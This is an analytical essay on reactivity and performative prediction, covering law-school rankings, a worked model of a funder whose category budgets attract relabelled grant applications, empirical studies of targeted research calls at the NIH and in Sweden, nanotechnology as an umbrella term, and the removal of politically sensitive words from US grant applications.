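In *Rankings and Reactivity*, Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder (2007) describe in detail how people behave when they are publicly measured. They use the term "reactivity" for people changing what they do because they are being evaluated, observed or measured. They interviewed staff at American law schools about the annual rankings in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*, which combine a school's reputation, its students' entrance test scores, its graduates' employment and other figures into one score.

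The first of the two mechanisms they describe is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Part of the score came from asking academics and lawyers to rate schools, most of which they hardly knew. Raters could fall back on the previous year's ranking, so a school's old rank influenced its new reputation. Applicants also used the rankings, so a school that slipped a few places for trivial reasons could lose strong students and become weaker.

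The other mechanism is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts of the same thing. A school that trained lawyers for poor neighbourhoods had been hard to compare with one that trained them for Wall Street. After each school was given a single score, anyone could see which was "better", and the first school's purpose did not count.

Some schools responded by shifting scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores and spending more on brochures to impress the people who filled in the reputation survey. Managing the figures became a large part of the job for deans and careers staff. Schools also gamed the ranking. For years it counted only full-time students' test scores, so a school could raise its average by admitting people with lower scores to its part-time programme. A school could also give its own unemployed graduates short-term jobs when employment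 was counted.

The part-time programme later became an example of a complete feedback loop. The magazine's old rule left out part-time students' scores, so schools moved students into part-time programmes, and this led the magazine to start counting those scores in 2009. The loop is better documented than most because the rule, the schools' response and the reason for the revision were all fairly public.

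Interviews are good evidence of how deans thought about the rankings but weaker evidence of what they would have done without them. Schools might have spent some of the scholarship money anyway to compete for students. Rankings probably also put more pressure on schools than research categories put on scientists. Every law school was on the same list and could rise only if another fell, whereas a scientist who dislikes a funder's categories can often apply somewhere else.

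### When repeated forecasts settle

Whether this kind of feedback fades or grows is partly a mathematical question. In *Performative Prediction*, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and colleagues (2020) studied predictions that alter what they predict. In one example, a bank judges a borrower likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank later refits its model to data on such borrowers, the data already reflect the old model. They asked when repeated refitting leads to a model that no longer changes.

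Their setting needs a few symbols.

- *θ* (theta) stands for the number or numbers that define the predictive model. For a funder forecasting a category's share of next year's applications, *θ* can simply be the forecast.
- *z* is what actually happens, here the share that arrives.
- *D*(*θ*) is the probability distribution of *z* when the predictor uses *θ*. Its dependence on *θ* is what makes the prediction performative.
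- *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) is the loss, a penalty for having used *θ* when the outcome was *z*.

At each round *t*, the predictor starts with a model *θ*ₜ, observes outcomes drawn from *D*(*θ*ₜ), and sets *θ*ₜ₊₁ to the model with the smallest average loss on those outcomes. A model is *performatively stable* if a round that starts with it returns the same model.

The result depends on three quantities.

- **Sensitivity, *ε*.** If the predictor changes the model by some distance, the distribution of outcomes moves by at most *ε* times that distance. (The distance between distributions is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which one would have to shift outcomes to turn one distribution into the other.)
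- **Strong convexity, *γ*.** The loss, plotted against *θ*, curves upwards at least as steeply as the parabola *γθ*²/2. A larger *γ* means that the data single out the best model more sharply.
- **Smoothness, *β*.** The slope of the loss with respect to *θ* changes by at most *β* for each unit of change in *θ*, and by at most *β* for each unit of change in *z*.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that if

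*ε* < *γ*/*β*

then there is exactly one stable model, and repeated refitting converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by *εβ*/*γ* or less.

If two predictors start with models a distance *d* apart, their outcomes differ by at most *εd*, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most *βεd*. Because each loss curves upwards at a rate of at least *γ*, the two best-fitting models are then at most *βεd*/*γ* apart. If *εβ*/*γ* is below 1, each round of refitting therefore brings the predictors closer together. When *ε* is equal to *γ*/*β* or larger, there are cases in which refitting never settles.

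A model is stable if the outcomes it brings about keep confirming it. It need not be the model with the lowest loss, since a different model might have produced outcomes that were easier to predict. A theorem bounds the gap between the two, but the loss only measures errors of prediction. If the people making the predictions care about something else, such as whether borrowers can repay or whether plant scientists do new experiments, the theorem guarantees nothing about it.

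### A funder whose forecast comes true

In an invented case simple enough to work by hand, a funder every year sets each category's share of the budget equal to its share of the previous year's applications. The budget share is therefore also a forecast that the category will have the same share of applications this year.

Without any encouragement, 10% of all applications would fall in the category. The budget attracts more, at the rate of half a percentage point of applications for each point of budget. If *b* is the budget share and *a* is the share of applications, both in percentage points, then

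*a* = 10 + 0.5*b*

and next year's *b* is this year's *a*. Of the applications that the budget attracts, four fifths are relabelled and one fifth are redirected. Assume that all the unprompted and redirected work has the content the funder has in mind, and that none of the relabelled work does. (In life, some relabelled work would fit its new name perfectly well.)

| | Budget share (the forecast) | Application share | Unprompted | Relabelled | Redirected | Forecast too low by |
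|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Year 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 10 | 6 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Year 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 10 | 7 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Settled | 20 | 20 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The error halves every year. The process settles where *a* and *b* are equal, so *a* = 10 + 0.5*a*, which gives *a* = 20%. At that point the funder's forecast is right, but only 12% of all applications have the content. The category's budget has doubled, but the amount of relevant work has risen by only a fifth.

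The theorem covers this case. If the loss is half the squared error, (*z* − *θ*)²/2, its slope with respect to *θ* is *θ* − *z*. This slope changes by one unit for each unit of *θ* or *z*, so *β* and *γ* are both 1. Convergence then requires *ε*, the sensitivity of the outcome to the forecast, to be below 1, and here it is 0.5. The settled forecast has no error, so it is also the best possible forecast, and the funder can learn nothing more by trying to improve it.

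The split between relabelling and redirection does not affect the forecast. If the split is reversed, so that four fifths of the response is redirection, the application shares are still 15%, 17.5%, 18.75% and finally 20%, but 18% of all applications then have the content. A funder could not distinguish the two cases from its budgets and application numbers, even with perfect records of both.

A stronger response makes the label less informative. If *r* is the response coefficient, which was 0.5 above, the share of applications using the category settles at 10/(1 − *r*) percent. When *r* is 0.8, 50% of applications use the category, and barely a third of those have the content. When *r* is 0.9, all applications use the category, so it no longer distinguishes between them, and 28% have the content.

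If the coefficient reaches 1, the process never settles. Each year's share is 10 points above the last (20%, 30%, 40% and so on), and every application is in the category by the ninth year. After that the formula would give more than 100%, which is impossible, so something outside the model has to stop the growth. The formula fails slightly before the theorem's condition does, because with any *r* between 0.9 and 1 it would converge to a share above 100%.

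A negative coefficient would describe researchers who avoid whatever the funder favours, perhaps because they expect it to be crowded. With a coefficient of −0.5, the share settles at about 6.7%. At −1, it keeps alternating between 0 and 10%, and the forecast is wrong by the full 10 points every year. This is a pure case of counterperformativity, because each forecast causes the outcome that refutes it.

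### What the model leaves out

The applicants' behaviour is the oddest part of this example. In the first year the category has 10% of the money and 15% of the applications, so its money per application is only two thirds of the funder's average, and everyone who relabelled has worse odds. Even at the end, when the shares are equal, relabelling brings no advantage. Applicants who knew the odds and cared about nothing else would never start relabelling, and the category would stay at 10%.

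So the model only works if applicants respond to the size of the budget and not to the number of competitors. They might do so because funders announce budgets before anyone knows how many people will apply, and because a scientist may take a growing budget as a sign of what reviewers will like in future. The funder might also be more generous than the model assumes. Suppose staff are impressed by the growth and give the category a share of the budget one and a half times its share of last year's applications. Each extra percentage point of applications then leads to 0.75 of a point more the next year, and the category settles at 40% of applications with 60% of the budget, so there is more money per application inside it than outside. If staff doubled the share instead, the category would never settle, even though the applicants' own response was still only 0.5, because the outcome depends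 on the strength of the whole feedback loop, including the funder's response.

The model also leaves out reviewers. Suppose they could spot every relabelled application, and the funder excluded these from its count. Only redirection would remain, with a coefficient of 0.1, and the category would settle at 11.1% of applications, all with the right content. This is slightly less relevant work than the 12% in the original example, because the relabelled applications had inflated the budget and the bigger budget had attracted a few people who really changed topic. But the funder would spend 11.1% of its budget on the category instead of 20%. Some rejected applicants might also change their experiments, which would raise the share of relevant work.

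The model also assumes that relabelled applications and redirected research would both end as soon as the funder closed the category. The relabelled applications would disappear at once, since a scientist can quickly change a title back. Some of the redirected work would probably continue, because redirecting a laboratory takes new equipment, new students and several years. The model leaves out selection as well, which would raise the unprompted 10% over time as the winning groups trained new applicants.

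That 10% could also change for reasons unrelated to the funder. If bad harvests raised it to 12%, the settled share would rise from 20% to 24%, because the feedback doubles any outside change. Staff would see the share grow by four percentage points, two more than the harvests would have caused without the feedback.

Finally, the funder in the example changes the category's budget but never its definition. The feedback therefore operates only through money and lacks the revision that a looping effect in Hacking's sense requires. If staff noticed that 40% of the applications in the category had the wrong content, they might tighten the definition, and applicants would then have a new text to match. The result would depend on how many applicants rewrote their titles and how many changed their experiments, and those numbers can't be derived algebraically.

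## Do targeted funding calls change what researchers study?

In the invented example, each extra percentage point of budget attracted half a point of applications, and a fifth of that response was new research. Economists and science policy researchers have tried to measure similar quantities for real funders, usually by comparing the wording of a call with that of scientists' applications and papers.

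The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, made 2% of its grants through targeted calls in 1985 and over 25% in 2015. The calls' share of NIH grant money rose from 5% to 33% over the same period (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024, *Unexpectedness in medical research*).

### How much does it cost to move a scientist?

Scientists can apply for NIH money through open competitions, where they can propose almost any health research, or through targeted calls. In a targeted call, the NIH sets money aside for a topic and convenes a panel of reviewers just for that call. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used responses to these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change what they study.

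NIH staff told Myers that some calls begin with a request from Congress. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, members of Congress asked for research on the virus, and the NIH then included it in a call alongside many other pathogens. Staff also use calls to fill gaps, meaning areas of science in which the NIH has no active grants. This helps the study's design, because scientists were probably not already rushing into subjects that the NIH needed to advertise.

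To measure how close a scientist was to a call, Myers used the algorithm behind the "related articles" feature of PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. It gives each topic in a text a weight of *λ*/√*f*, where *λ* rises with the number of times the text mentions the topic and *f* is how common the topic is across all texts. To calculate the similarity of two texts, the algorithm multiplies each topic's weight in one text by its weight in the other, then adds up the results. A topic that appears in both texts therefore counts in proportion to 1/*f*. If "sorghum" is a hundred times rarer than "plant", sharing it counts a hundred times as much, other things being equal.

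Myers compared scientists' earlier papers with the calls they could have answered, which gave 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call. Scientists applied in only about one pair in 1,800. He then estimated

probability of applying = *α* + *σ* × similarity + *φ* × money + *δ* × expected rivals

The last term, the number of expected rivals, is included because large calls attract many applicants, and expecting many rivals discourages scientists from applying. Nobody can observe how many rivals a scientist expected, so Myers first predicted each scientist's chance of applying from similarity and money alone. He then added up the chances of all the other scientists and used the total as the number of expected rivals. In one version of the model, leaving out rivals lowers the estimated effect of money by about two fifths.

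In that version, which includes rivals, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised the chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000, compared with 4.1 in 10,000 for a one-standard-deviation increase in money. In other versions that use the same units, similarity mattered three to six times as much as money. The effect of similarity is concentrated among the most similar scientists. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a short summary of the article, being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

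Comparing the two effects shows how much funding it takes to move a scientist to a less familiar topic. In *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides, Myers (2024) estimates that a scientist will accept a topic about 0.1% less similar to her past work in return for 1% more expected funding. Moving her by one standard deviation in similarity takes a fourfold increase in funding.

One standard deviation is not much of a change. The appendix illustrates it with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would be testing a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A project one standard deviation further away would be testing a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, still in rhesus monkeys. (The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) prices the same step at an extra $1 million a year, but it describes a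 working paper, and the published abstract gives no dollar figure.)

If these estimates are roughly right, a call mostly attracts researchers who already work on its topic. The appendix has other signs of this selection. New investigators made up about 20% of applicants to targeted calls, compared with 26% for comparable open competitions. The targeted applicants were also more likely to have a medical degree and to study human subjects. In the published article, Myers concludes that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants.

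Applications to the targeted calls were less similar to the applicants' earlier work than open applications were, so the calls seem to have drawn some scientists away from their usual subjects. But a scientist who redescribed her old project in the vocabulary of the call would also appear to have moved. If some of Myers's applicants did this, getting a scientist to change experiments costs more than he estimated.

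Evidence also suggests that relabelling has limits. If a new title were enough to win a targeted grant, scientists from distant fields could have applied in large numbers, but they mostly did not. At the invented funder, by contrast, applicants crowded into a category where their odds were worse. At the NIH, targeted awards were about 9% larger in their first year than open awards in the same research area, and 22% larger when Myers compared awards made to the same scientist. In his slides, Myers also describes targeted applications as more likely to win, but this must depend on the comparison, because in one of his samples 47% of targeted applications and 50% of open ones won.

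Myers reasons that if changing topic took no effort, scientists would keep entering the better-funded competition until its advantage disappeared. A lasting advantage therefore suggests that switching is difficult. But scientists might also avoid a topic they could easily take up because they find it dull or unpromising. This is a real possibility because staff aim some calls at neglected subjects, and Myers acknowledges in the appendix that the size of the advantage alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The model of who applies is better evidence, because it compares scientists whose research is more or less similar to the topic of the same call.

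Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked professors at the 150 US universities with the most research funding to imagine receiving a grant that they could spend on any research. They randomly varied the grant's size and length, and asked how it would change the professors' work. One possible answer was "Pursue projects less related to your current work". Realistic changes to the grant, of 15–30%, altered the chance of choosing any given answer by only one or two percentage points. Larger grants, if anything, made professors more likely to expand their existing projects.

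The experiment measured what scientists said they would do with hypothetical grants, and it compared grants with each other rather than with no grant. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a slightly bigger grant would lead scientists to take up something new. Myers and Tham conclude that the design of grants affects who applies more than it affects what the winners then do.

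### Applying and winning

Unsuccessful applicants help separate the effect of a funding call from the effect of its money, because they responded to the call but weren't funded. If calls change research by paying for it, successful applicants should move towards the topic and unsuccessful ones should mostly stay where they were. If calls work by getting people to think about a topic, both groups should move towards it.

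*Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) examines 21 calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research held between 2011 and 2018, on topics including cybersecurity, materials for energy and infection biology. The foundation funded 152 of the 1,234 applications it received, or about one in eight.

The study drew its comparison group from everyone in Sweden who had published in a call's subject areas within a year of the call, a median of about 6,100 people per call. It matched applicants with non-applicants who had similar careers and publication records, and whose papers had been about as similar to the call as the applicants' papers in each of the five preceding years.

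Mancuso and Broström measured similarity with latent semantic analysis, which reduces texts to a limited number of themes (here 200) made up of words that tend to occur together. A paper on solar cells can therefore count as close to a call about photovoltaics without using that word. They compared each call with the titles and abstracts of every scientist's papers from five years before the call to five years after it. Then they subtracted the change in similarity among non-applicants from the change among applicants.

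Applicants' research moved towards the topic of the funding call by 0.123 standard deviations more than that of matched non-applicants. The research of losing applicants alone moved by 0.116. Winners' research moved 0.016 less than losers', but this difference was not statistically significant.

Mancuso and Broström found that winners did not publish significantly more than losers. This is evidence against the explanation that winning seemed to have no effect because winners hired postdocs and published many more papers, diluting the ones that fit the call. They also found signs that junior men who won moved away from the call's topic, perhaps because these men had already gone on to the next fashionable subject. But Mancuso and Broström had tested many subgroups by then, so this result could easily be chance.

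Mancuso and Broström conclude that the foundation changed research mostly by issuing calls. In their view, writing a proposal gives scientists ideas and contacts they keep using whether or not they win. A targeted grant then works rather like a prize, which rewards people who were already well placed and also motivates some who don't get it. They suggest that funders could do less to hold winners to the original plan.

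Ayoubi and colleagues' (2019) study of 775 applicants to a Swiss scheme for interdisciplinary research, which Mancuso and Broström discuss, provides some support for this. Applicants published more than comparable scientists who hadn't applied, again whether or not they won. They also received fewer citations per paper, apparently because they had entered fields where they weren't yet known. These results suggest that applying for a grant can change someone's research, but because the scheme did not set a topic, they provide little evidence about whether naming a category does.

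The advice to funders goes further than the evidence supports. Losing applicants may have found money elsewhere, as Mancuso and Broström expect. If so, the study compares scientists funded by this foundation with scientists funded by others, and cannot show what they would have done without funding. There were also only 152 winners, so the study could have missed a modest effect of winning.

The shift may also be relabelling. Someone who has spent weeks describing her work in a funder's vocabulary can easily reuse those sentences in her next abstract, while new experiments usually require money. A shift that is just as large without the grant as with it therefore looks more like relabelling than new research. Latent semantic analysis offers some protection against confusing the two, because one fashionable word won't change a paper's measured content much, but rewriting the whole abstract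 might.

The shift is also small. Applicants made up about 0.8% of the scientists who could have applied. If nobody else responded, the average of the whole pool would move by only about a thousandth of a standard deviation. This probably understates the effect, because non-applicants may also read a call and move towards it, which would make the applicants' shift look smaller.

Myers reached a different result about winners. In his slides, he says that targeted grants caused significant and persistent changes in the winners' research direction, but Mancuso and Broström report that his article found the effect fades within five years. The appendix plots only the first five years after the award decision, so the two descriptions may partly reflect different readings of the same curve. Either way, the NIH winners seem to have changed direction more than the Swedish winners. Mancuso and Broström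 suggest this may be because biomedicine is different or because the two studies measured similarity differently.

### Were the applicants already on their way?

Suppose the sorghum scientist started heating her pots two years before the climate resilience call and has not yet published anything about it. She applies because she has already begun the work. A colleague with the same publication record has no such experiments under way and doesn't apply. Over the next few years she publishes her papers on heat, whether or not she won the grant, while he continues to publish on drought. The call did not cause her published work to shift towards its topic.

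This explanation predicts nearly everything that Mancuso and Broström found. Unsuccessful applicants would shift as much as successful ones, and the shift would level off once the existing experiments were published. In Mancuso and Broström's data, it levels off from the third year. But a project that someone thought of while writing the application could follow much the same timetable, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

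Mancuso and Broström matched scientists on how similar their past work was to the topic over five years, which removes those who were visibly closer to it, and they found no difference in trends before the call. But they acknowledge that publication records don't show unpublished experiments. They expect this problem to be small because a targeted call gives scientists less freedom to propose what they are already doing. Myers's results suggest otherwise, since the scientists most likely to answer a call are those whose work is already very close to it.

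Older applications to other funders, including rejected ones, would help because they show what researchers planned before they saw the call. Randomizing the order of the calls would be better still. The Swedish foundation issues two or three of these calls a year, so it could list eight suitable topics and choose at random which to announce first. On average, scientists close to the announced topics and those close to the postponed ones would then be equally likely to have been moving toward those topics already. The foundation would lose little if it had no preference about the order.

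### What projects promise and what papers report

If applicants relabel their work, their project descriptions should fit the funder's categories better than their papers do. Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues compared descriptions and papers for 26,510 health projects from the European Union's research programmes and the NIH in *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research*.

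EU policymakers wanted health research to move closer to patient care. The researchers therefore sorted projects into five levels: basic biomedical research, treatment, diagnosis and screening, risk factors in the population, and health management and policy. They classified a small set of project descriptions by hand and trained a program on them to sort the rest. They trained a second program to sort the resulting papers into the same levels.

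The EU project descriptions changed sharply. In the programme that ran from 2007, projects were spread fairly evenly across the levels, apart from a small share on risk factors. In its successor, Horizon 2020, more than a third were about management and policy, 30% were about diagnosis and screening, and less than 5% were basic biomedical research.

This was probably not a general trend in European biology. The European Research Council, which the EU also funds, lets life scientists choose their own topics, and over 80% of its projects were basic biomedical research in both periods. The council funds a different kind of scientist, so the comparison is imperfect, but it makes the calls a likely cause of the change. In one of the NIH's mostly researcher-led schemes, basic research fell only from 72% to 67%.

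The papers from EU projects moved in the same direction as the descriptions, but less far. Basic biomedical research dominated the papers from the earlier programme and lost a substantial part of its share under Horizon 2020. Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues still describe it as the largest of the five classes of papers across all the funding schemes they studied, which means it had at least 20% of the papers. If this also holds for Horizon 2020 alone, basic research accounted for less than 5% of that programme's projects but at least 20% of its papers. The European Research Council's papers were more than 70% basic in both periods.

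This would be expected if laboratory scientists had learned to describe molecular biology as research on health systems, but it does not prove that they did. Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues followed funding schemes, not individuals, so the change in projects could be pure selection, with health policy researchers winning grants that laboratory scientists used to win. Selection does not explain the gap between projects and papers, but several things other than relabelling could.

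A large EU project usually involves many groups. Suppose five partners work on hospital policy and write reports for ministries, while a sixth runs a laboratory and publishes ten papers. The program would correctly label the project as policy and most of its papers as basic research, even though every partner did what it had promised. Journals also tend to reward different work than funders do, so even a single group may publish the more basic part of its results.

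**The two programs may also classify similar research differently.** Because they were trained on different examples, the program for projects could label a study of a blood protein that might reveal early cancer as diagnosis, while the program for papers labels it as basic research. Experts agreed with the first program on 82% of the projects they checked. The second was correct about 95% of the time, but it was tested on papers that a researcher had picked because they clearly belonged to one level. If each program classified research consistently over time, the difference between them would distort the shares in each period more than the change between periods, but it could still account for part of the gap. Running both programs on the same texts would show how much.

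Aslan and colleagues used the same categories for grants and papers. In 2008, at Congress's request, the NIH began sorting its grants into 212 categories of diseases, conditions and research areas. There are now 293. Since the NIH does not sort the resulting papers, Aslan and colleagues trained a program on NIH grant abstracts and their categories, then used it to categorize the papers. They called a paper's category "unexpected" if the grant that funded the paper did not have it.

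Of about 1.25 million pairings of a grant with a paper, 70% had at least one unexpected category. On average, 40% of a paper's categories were unexpected. Some categories nearly duplicate each other, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health". Grouping similar categories into 32 clusters lowered the figures to 58% and 33%. In 11% of the pairings, the paper shared no cluster with its grant.

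The 70% figure is less dramatic than it sounds. The average grant has about six categories. If a paper also has six and the program gets each one wrong 5% of the time, 26% of papers would have at least one wrong category. Even on grant abstracts it had not seen before, the program's categories overlapped with the NIH's by only 80%.

Many papers also have more than one grant. The 1.25 million pairings involve about 716,000 different papers, or roughly 1.7 grants per paper. If a cancer grant and a diabetes grant both support a paper on cancer in diabetics, that paper has an unexpected category relative to each grant, even though everyone involved expected it to cover both diseases.

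The result is not entirely an artefact, however. Two experts manually classified 38 disease grants and one paper from each, without knowing which abstracts belonged together. They put the grant and the paper in different categories in 18 of the 19 pairs that the program had marked as unexpected, but in only 4 of the other 19.

Grants from targeted calls led to slightly more papers with unexpected categories than other grants did. If the calls had kept scientists to a subject, one would expect fewer. Perhaps some applicants relabelled their projects to fit the call and then carried on as before. But a scientist who moved into a new subject might also publish a mixture of new and old work, and would look the same in these data. Aslan and colleagues did not set out to test for relabelling.

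### What the designs can distinguish

| Study | Redirection | Selection | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myers | Occurs, but a small change of topic needs much more money | Strong evidence that scientists close to a topic apply far more often | Looks like a change of topic, so real changes may cost even more |
| Mancuso and Broström | Possible, but small, and no larger among winners | Cannot explain the shift, because they follow the same people; scientists already on their way may still have chosen to apply | Could produce the whole shift |
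| Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues | Possible, but they do not follow individuals | Could explain the change in EU projects | Could explain the gap between projects and papers |
| Aslan and colleagues | Papers often leave their grant's categories, for unknown reasons | Not tested | One possible reason why targeted grants lead to slightly more unexpected categories |

The evidence best supports selection. Myers's estimates are based on millions of possible applications, and similarity matters more than money in every version of his model that measures the two in the same units. Calls probably also redirect some researchers, at least among NIH winners, but these studies give no reason to expect a call to move many scientists from drought research to flood research.

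Relabelling is the hardest of the three to estimate, because all four studies rely on short texts that authors write partly to impress someone. The Swedish foundation gave Mancuso and Broström all its applications, including the rejected ones. A researcher with similar access could compare what applicants proposed with the methods sections of papers they published before and after the call.

None of these designs tests whether funders revise their priorities in response to the research. The EU's priorities changed through negotiations between its institutions, and Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues do not trace those negotiations back to any change in the research. The NIH comes closer, because its staff look for subjects with no active grants and issue calls to fill the gaps. If a call succeeded, the gap would close and staff would have a reason to drop the topic from later calls. This feedback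 loop would limit its own growth, unlike the loop created when a funder gives more money to categories that already attract applications. Showing that this feedback occurs would require following the same topics through several rounds of calls and recording why staff kept or dropped each one.

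## How researchers rename their work to fit a funder's categories

Scientists know whether their own experiments changed, which the statistical studies of funding calls could not show. Because scientists have little reason to announce that they changed only the title, much of what they have told interviewers and journalists is anonymous, second-hand or several years late. Old proposals and press releases are a useful check because they show how people described the work at the time.

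### Nanotechnology before and after the money

In early 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a joint effort by many US government agencies. It defined nanotechnology mainly by size, as the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Large molecules, the particles in many catalysts and some of the fine structure of metals fall within that range. Many chemists, physicists and materials scientists could therefore truthfully say that they had been doing nanotechnology for years.

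Slate's *Why I'm Suffering From Nanotechnology Fatigue* recalls that in 1989 hardly anyone talked about "nanotechnology", although its author, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, was working with people who engineered nanoparticles to make better catalysts. About ten years later, chemists, physicists and even some biologists became nanotechnologists almost overnight, "at least in public". A colleague called the word "a 14-letter fast-track to funding". Some scientists admitted privately that it was a convenient label for what they had been doing for years.

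Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, found support for this in older documents. Two Nobel Prizes now count as highlights in the history of nanotechnology: the 1986 physics prize for the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image single atoms, and the 1996 chemistry prize for fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. Neither the 1986 press release nor the speech by the microscope's inventors mentioned nanotechnology, and the inventors placed their work in surface science. Supporters of nanotechnology later used the two prizes to argue for the field's importance. This is pure relabelling, because the research had ended years earlier and can't have changed to suit the new name.

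Research centres also added "nanotechnology" to their names, a trend that began before the initiative and strengthened after it. Publishers had launched 18 journals devoted to the subject by 1998 and 165 by 2010. A new journal is harder to interpret than a new name, because it may print papers that would otherwise have appeared in chemistry or physics journals, but it also brings papers from both fields to the same readers.

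Eric Drexler had the most reason to object. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* had introduced many people to the idea of manufacturing things atom by atom, which was what he meant by nanotechnology. In a 2004 essay he complained that a vastly broader definition had let specialists attach the excitement about his idea to unrelated research. Rip and Voß describe how scientists in the new mainstream dismissed atom-by-atom manufacturing as science fiction. Drexler called their work superficial and claimed the "real" nanotechnology for himself, but he lost the argument. The new definition excluded his programme, which had made the name famous, and included research that had previously been done without it. Drexler had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the Cambridge catalysts suggest that he was right about the relabelling.

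### Umbrella terms and the pressure to be useful

Rip and Voß call nanotechnology an umbrella term, a broad label that joins varied research under one promise to funders. They describe a kind of market in which scientists adjust their proposals to match the political agenda, sometimes in content and "definitely in terms of terminology", while officials look for promising fields that they can defend to politicians. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative brought the two sides together. Mihail Roco, the National Science Foundation's adviser on nanotechnology, organised a meeting across agencies in 1997, and a working group spent 1998 developing a shared vision. The initiative promised a third industrial revolution. Other countries compared their spending with America's and argued that they must not fall behind.

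At first, nanotechnology funding gave scientists a lot of freedom. By the late 2000s, the promise that had attracted the funding had become a reason for politicians to demand useful results. The Dutch programme NanoNed, which ran from 2003 to 2010, presented its themes as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor, NanoNextNL, had to explain what much of its work could contribute to energy, water, health or food. Politicians also wanted 15% of the money to go to research related to nanotechnology's possible risks.

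Researchers could meet the first of these demands with more relabelling. A physicist who studies how liquids pass through tiny pores could put "water purification" in the title without changing the research. The money for risk research is more likely to have changed the work, since somebody has to find out whether the particles are toxic, though Dutch politicians also accepted research "indirectly related" to risk. Rip and Voß don't compare the experiments in the two programmes, so their account is good evidence that funders pressed for relevance but much weaker evidence that laboratories made their research more relevant.

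They also admit to a small part in the process. They write that studying an umbrella term reinforces its status, even if the study examines the term critically.

### Words that researchers remove

A list of suspect words also classifies research, into a single category that researchers want to avoid. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five NIH grants, four of them for studies of sexual behaviour. The House of Representatives rejected the proposal by two votes. That October, a congressional staff member meant to send the NIH a list of ten grants but mistakenly sent a list of more than 250, held by 157 scientists. A Christian lobbying group, the Traditional Values Coalition, later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed all the grants, defended them and cancelled none.

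In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) asked the scientists how they had responded. She interviewed 30 of them in 2005 and 2006, then sent a survey to all 162 people whose grants had come up in the controversy, and 82 replied.

Half of the researchers surveyed (51%) said they now removed "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS", "sex workers" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of their NIH applications. One respondent wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Most considered such changes cosmetic.

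About a quarter (24%) went beyond changing words and changed their research, although nobody had lost any money. Some 7% had reframed studies to make them less sensitive, and 17% had dropped studies or decided not to renew them. Three times as many had changed words as had dropped studies. Kempner's abstract says that a quarter eliminated entire topics, which is more than her results support. One scientist gave up studying single people with minority sexual preferences and turned to sexual health in heterosexual marriages. Another team had already received reviewers' comments on a proposal about men who have sex with men, but put off revising it.

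Some changes were hard to classify as either renaming the research or changing it. NIH project officers often advised scientists to remove certain words, and a few of the scientists said following this advice could amount to "doing a different project".

Half the people Kempner contacted did not complete the survey, and they may differ from those who did. Even if none of the nonrespondents had changed anything, the 42 or so people who removed words would still be 26% of everyone she contacted, and the 14 or so who dropped studies would be 9%. Three people declined because they feared a subpoena for the data, so Kempner suspects that the survey missed some of the most frightened scientists. Her respondents were explaining decisions from two or three years earlier, and she had no comparison group, so she does not claim to have shown that the controversy caused the changes.

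Kempner couldn't use the NIH's public database to check whether funding for sex research had fallen, because once scientists delete the terms used in a keyword search, the results show a decline whether or not there was one.

### American grants since 2025

The same problem affects the best-known figures on climate research under the second Trump administration. National Science Foundation grants that mentioned "climate change" in the title or abstract fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025, according to a count by the news organisation Grist in Government Executive's *At the National Science Foundation, 'climate change' is disappearing from proposals* (2026). That is a fall of 83%, although the article gives it as 77%. Foundation staff approved fewer climate grants, and applicants also avoided the phrase. Mentions of "extreme weather" rose, which is consistent with applicants renaming their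 work, but the article doesn't give the size of the rise. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the fall came from renaming.

Some researchers rename their work to suit funders. Trent Ford, the state climatologist of Illinois, told Grist that he now writes "weather extremes" or "weather variability", and that grants obviously about climate change "get through with no problem" if they avoid the phrase. Ethan Roberts, a union president at an Agriculture Department laboratory, described a subtler change, in which a study of how weather affects soybean disease becomes a study of the disease and how it behaves under certain conditions. The plants and measurements could be the same in both. But Roberts also said that scientists were adapting their research to White House priorities.

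Another Agriculture Department scientist described a project on growing plants without soil that "really didn't have anything to do with climate change", but that someone had labelled climate research to please the Biden administration. The label made no difference to the research itself until the new administration cancelled everything marked "CC", including this project.

BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* summarises a more careful comparison, a study of 17,701 newly awarded NIH grants. The researchers counted words that news reports had identified as politically sensitive, from "abortion" to "women". Their frequency fell by 25% between January 2024 and June 2025. But the sharpest drop, from 11.11 to 5.42 per 1,000 words, came between October and November 2024, before the new administration took office. Scientists would normally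 have written those grants' abstracts well before the election, so much of that drop probably has another cause, such as a different mix of grants from month to month.

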